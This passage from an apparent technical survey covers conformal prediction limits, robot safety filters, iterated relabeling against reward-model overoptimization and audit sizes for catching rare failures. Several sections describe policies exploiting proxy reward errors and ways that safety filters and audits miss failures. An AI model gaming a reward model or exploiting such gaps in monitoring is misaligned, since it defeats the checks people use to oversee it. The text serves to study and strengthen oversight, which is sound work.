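The rule requires neither the prior for the discrepancy that the Kennedy-O'Hagan model needs nor the single-peaked distribution that the three-sigma cutoff needs. But the 90% is an average over cases. If a fifth of a robot's steps are hard, a world model could stay within the limit on every easy step but only half of the hard ones, and still average 90%.

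### A safety filter that uses the residual

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a safety filter that uses measured errors. The filter is a program that replaces a robot's next action with a recovery action if the original looks dangerous. It predicts the next latent state with a world model and scores that state's safety with a second network trained inside the world model. Since the prediction may be wrong, the filter searches all states within some radius of it and uses the lowest safety score it finds.

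After each step, the encoder infers the actual latent state from new camera images, and the distance between the predicted and inferred states is the residual. The filter uses past residuals to set the next radius. Let $\alpha$ be the target rate of misses, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the residual exceeded the radius at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The filter updates a running value $\alpha_t$:

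$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The next radius is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the residuals so far. Cao and Bansal set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\lambda$ to 0.05, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These changes cancel out at four hits per miss, which is the target miss rate of 20%.

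This adaptive version works for any sequence of residuals, exchangeable or not, because the radius becomes infinite if $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, and an infinite radius can't miss. After $T$ steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With these settings, that is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

An infinite radius would include meaningless states and make the filter far too cautious, so Cao and Bansal cap it. In simulation, they chose the cap from 100 recorded runs so that a new run should exceed it in no more than 10% of its steps, with 95% probability. Their theorem guarantees, with the same probability, that the residual exceeds the capped radius in at most 30% of steps plus an allowance for short runs, which comes to 47% for a run of 100 steps. The settings for their real robot give 45% plus the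 allowance, with only 75% probability. The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and it does not limit the number of accidents.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm level until the car crashed, but the residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time. In another, a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival filter.

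A filter based on disagreement did well in some tests. It rescued many throws when the tomato was suddenly jerked out of the dustpan. When Cao and Bansal introduced timing errors in simulation, it had the fewest failures of all the filters, though it often stalled the robot before the task was done.

The residual's main weakness is that it reacts only after the next image has arrived, as on the slippery floor that Khan and Šiljak tested. A robot that has had accurate predictions for a minute may have a small radius when it first reaches ice, and if the first slide causes an accident, the residual comes too late to prevent it. The residual is also not a fully independent measurement, because the encoder infers the actual state from the world model's prediction as well as the new images.

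### Why optimization breaks the guarantee

Ordinary conformal prediction fails when an optimizer chooses the new cases. The reward model described earlier scores ordinary responses correctly but overrates one odd response in a thousand. Errors measured on randomly sampled responses would almost all be zero, so the 90% limit would almost certainly be zero too. That limit holds for 99.9% of new randomly sampled responses but only 37% of best-of-1,000 winners, because the other 63% of winners are odd.

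*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same problem in molecular design. A designer fits a model to measured molecules and then uses it to propose new ones, so the new molecules depend on the old data. Policy training repeats this process, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update violates exchangeability. The safety filter can violate it even without training, because its recovery actions may lead to states absent from the recorded runs.

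A conformal threshold loses its guarantee when an assumption is violated, but it may still work. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) used one to detect failures of a two-armed robot, and reports that it was effective even though the data violated exchangeability. Without the guarantee, a developer has to rely on tests of the threshold, as with any other uncertainty estimate.

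### What the corrections cost

If the inputs change but the right answers don't, the developer can reweight the old errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each measured case a weight $w_i$, the probability of its input now divided by its probability when the developer measured it, and computes the limit from the weighted errors. This uses up data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases:

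$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 measured responses have become 50 times as likely and the rest about half as likely. The effective number of measurements is then only 40. A developer can calculate the weights for a language model because it assigns a probability to every response, but no weight can make up for a kind of response that the old model never produced. Reweighting also can't help when the same action now has a different result, as on a slippery floor.

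Using these limits to choose a policy creates a further bias. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain that if a developer estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the most ambitious one that looks safe, the choice favors policies whose risk was underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, with risk in place of reward. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely any action may become, loosening the cap only as far as the measured data allow.

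A limit of this kind controls risk by capping how much more common failures can become. If 0.1% of the safe policy's responses are failures and no response becomes more than 20 times as likely, at most 2% of the new policy's responses are failures. The limit also prevents the new policy from moving far from the safe one, although Prinster and colleagues found that moderate limits sometimes improved the search for new molecules by avoiding wasted tests. The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change.

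Other corrections accept a weaker or wider limit. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* enlarges the safety radius in proportion to the change in policy, which requires knowing how strongly the environment reacts to policy changes. *C-GRPO* (2026) lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. If the original coverage is 90% and the distance is 0.3, this kind of bound guarantees only 60%. In the paper's tests, coverage stayed well above the bound, even on questions very different from the calibration problems.

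*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead keeps a planner inside a region of latent states that contains most of the calibration data. This leaves the planner fewer plans to choose from. The region is also an ellipsoid, so it depends on a distance measure that may be uninformative when the latent space has many dimensions. A developer can also collect new data after the policy has nearly settled. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that limits calibrated at that point remain approximately valid, though the guarantee is weaker the further the policy still is from equilibrium.

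### Measuring risk instead of model error

A developer who wants to prevent accidents may do better by measuring the danger directly. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner drew 50 action sequences, predicted ten steps of each, and chose the one with the lowest cost, which was essentially the distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty. The table shows how often the robot crashed with each penalty, over 200 runs per setting.

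| Weight | Model uncertainty | Learned crash predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

With 200 runs, chance could explain part of the rise from 26% to 34%, but not the fall to 1%. The uncertainty was a poor guide to danger, since its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative because the world model predicted them well once the robot had seen them.

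However, the two penalties measure different things. Model uncertainty is supposed to indicate where predictions are wrong, and a world model can predict a crash perfectly. The planner's objective didn't otherwise include avoiding obstacles, and only the distance penalty added that goal. So the experiment is good evidence against using model uncertainty as a measure of danger, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty reveals model errors.

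The distance was also only partly measured. The planner used the obstacles' observed positions, held fixed for all ten steps, but took the robot's future positions from the candidate plan, so it still needed a reasonable prediction of where the robot would go. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in action can cause a crash. Wang also recommends checking any proposed warning signal against recorded outcomes before using it.

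### Relabeling in rounds

For a reward model, the equivalent of a robot's residual is a fresh judgment of a response from the current policy. If an exact check exists, such as comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, a developer can apply it to every response during training. Otherwise people have to judge a sample, and the developer can retrain the reward model on their judgments.

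Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this for four rounds. In each round, the current policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of human judges. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on the labels and optimized a policy against it.

In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the original model, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

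Relabeling in rounds resembles the waves of history matching, where each wave runs the simulator in the region that the previous wave didn't rule out. But history matching only removes settings, so its region can't grow, whereas a newly trained policy can produce responses that no earlier round covered. When Wolf and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, errors from earlier rounds didn't carry over. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

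Collecting labels during training can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a nine-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons, using uncertainty to help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The method changed several parts of training at once, so the gain can't be attributed to fresh labels alone. A large reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the language model wasn't penalized for learning any errors in those labels. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, is an extrapolation.

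### Random or targeted labels?

Since labels are expensive, a developer might label only the responses where the reward model seems likely to be wrong. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) tested this by selecting responses that the reward model scored highly but the language model rarely produced, or the reverse. On a helpfulness task, retraining on these responses raised the final score to 3.36, compared with 1.03 for an equal number of random responses. A stricter cutoff selected fewer responses but gave better results. However, the researchers had deliberately limited the reward model's training data, which left large gaps to find, and they used other models to label the responses.

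*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage for targeted over random selection in a more typical setting. The researchers trained language models of up to seven billion parameters directly on comparisons of the models' own latest responses. Their targeted method favored prompts with unpredictable responses and pairs with a large implied difference in reward. Each update took about 20 times as long as with random selection, and the resulting models won no more comparisons. The method helped one fragile model, which on average lost about 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on general tests when trained on randomly selected comparisons and almost none when trained on targeted ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's latest responses are already informative, so a random sample is hard to improve on.

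The benefit also depends on what the labels are for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that 5,000 to 10,000 targeted pairs could train a language model better than 60,000 random ones. For reward models, matching the full dataset's performance took about 40,000 pairs, and random selection did well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) improved reward models by asking about pairs with nearly equal scores. But in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no targeted method beat its random version on simulated control tasks with crowd-sourced human preferences. Gleave and Irving had found the same with summaries.

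Targeted labeling can only find errors that its signal responds to, so disagreement between reward models won't point to an error they all share. A targeted sample also overrepresents suspicious responses, so developers can't use it alone to estimate how often the policy fails. A developer who targets most labels should therefore also label a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

### How many audits does it take to find a rare failure?

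Suppose a fraction $p$ of a policy's responses are failures, and a developer audits $n$ of them at random. The chance that none of the audited responses is a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice only half of the failures they see.

| Failure rate | Audits needed | Audits needed if reviewers miss half |
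|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

If 2,995 audits find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but a chatbot that gives a million responses a day could still fail hundreds of times daily.

The choice of responses to audit matters more than the number of audits. A 95% chance of finding the odd response takes 2,995 audits of ordinary responses, but only three audits of winners of best-of-1,000 selection.

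Reviewers can also flag good responses by mistake. If they do this 1% of the time, an audit of 2,995 responses with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will turn up about 30 false alarms and three real failures. Someone must then re-examine every flagged response, preferably with better evidence than the first reviewer had.

### When the measurement is wrong

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested game-playing agents that predict a distribution of future scores for each action. Some predictions implied that two actions differed in risk, so a cautious player might choose differently from one who cared only about the average score. To check these predictions, Prasad restarted each game from saved states 2,000 times per action. In simple video games, the results refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted differences, depending on the game and type of agent. In a test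 game with known gambles, the same procedure confirmed 96% to 100% of the real differences.

Two earlier versions of the check had given wrong answers. In the first, copying a saved game also copied its random number generator, so every repeat played out identically and all the predicted risk looked false. The second used only 200 repeats and a fixed threshold, and appeared to confirm two-thirds of the predictions. Prasad later found that all of these confirmations were noise.

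Human judgments are harder to correct, because nobody can check them against a known answer. A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make independent mistakes, as in the two-anchor correction for ensembles, but not if both prefer the same confident, wrong answer. An exact checker avoids this problem only for the property it tests. For example, a program that compares final answers will accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

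Even a perfect measurement covers only the case measured. An audit of last month's responses provides little evidence about a new group of users, or about a policy the developer has since trained further.
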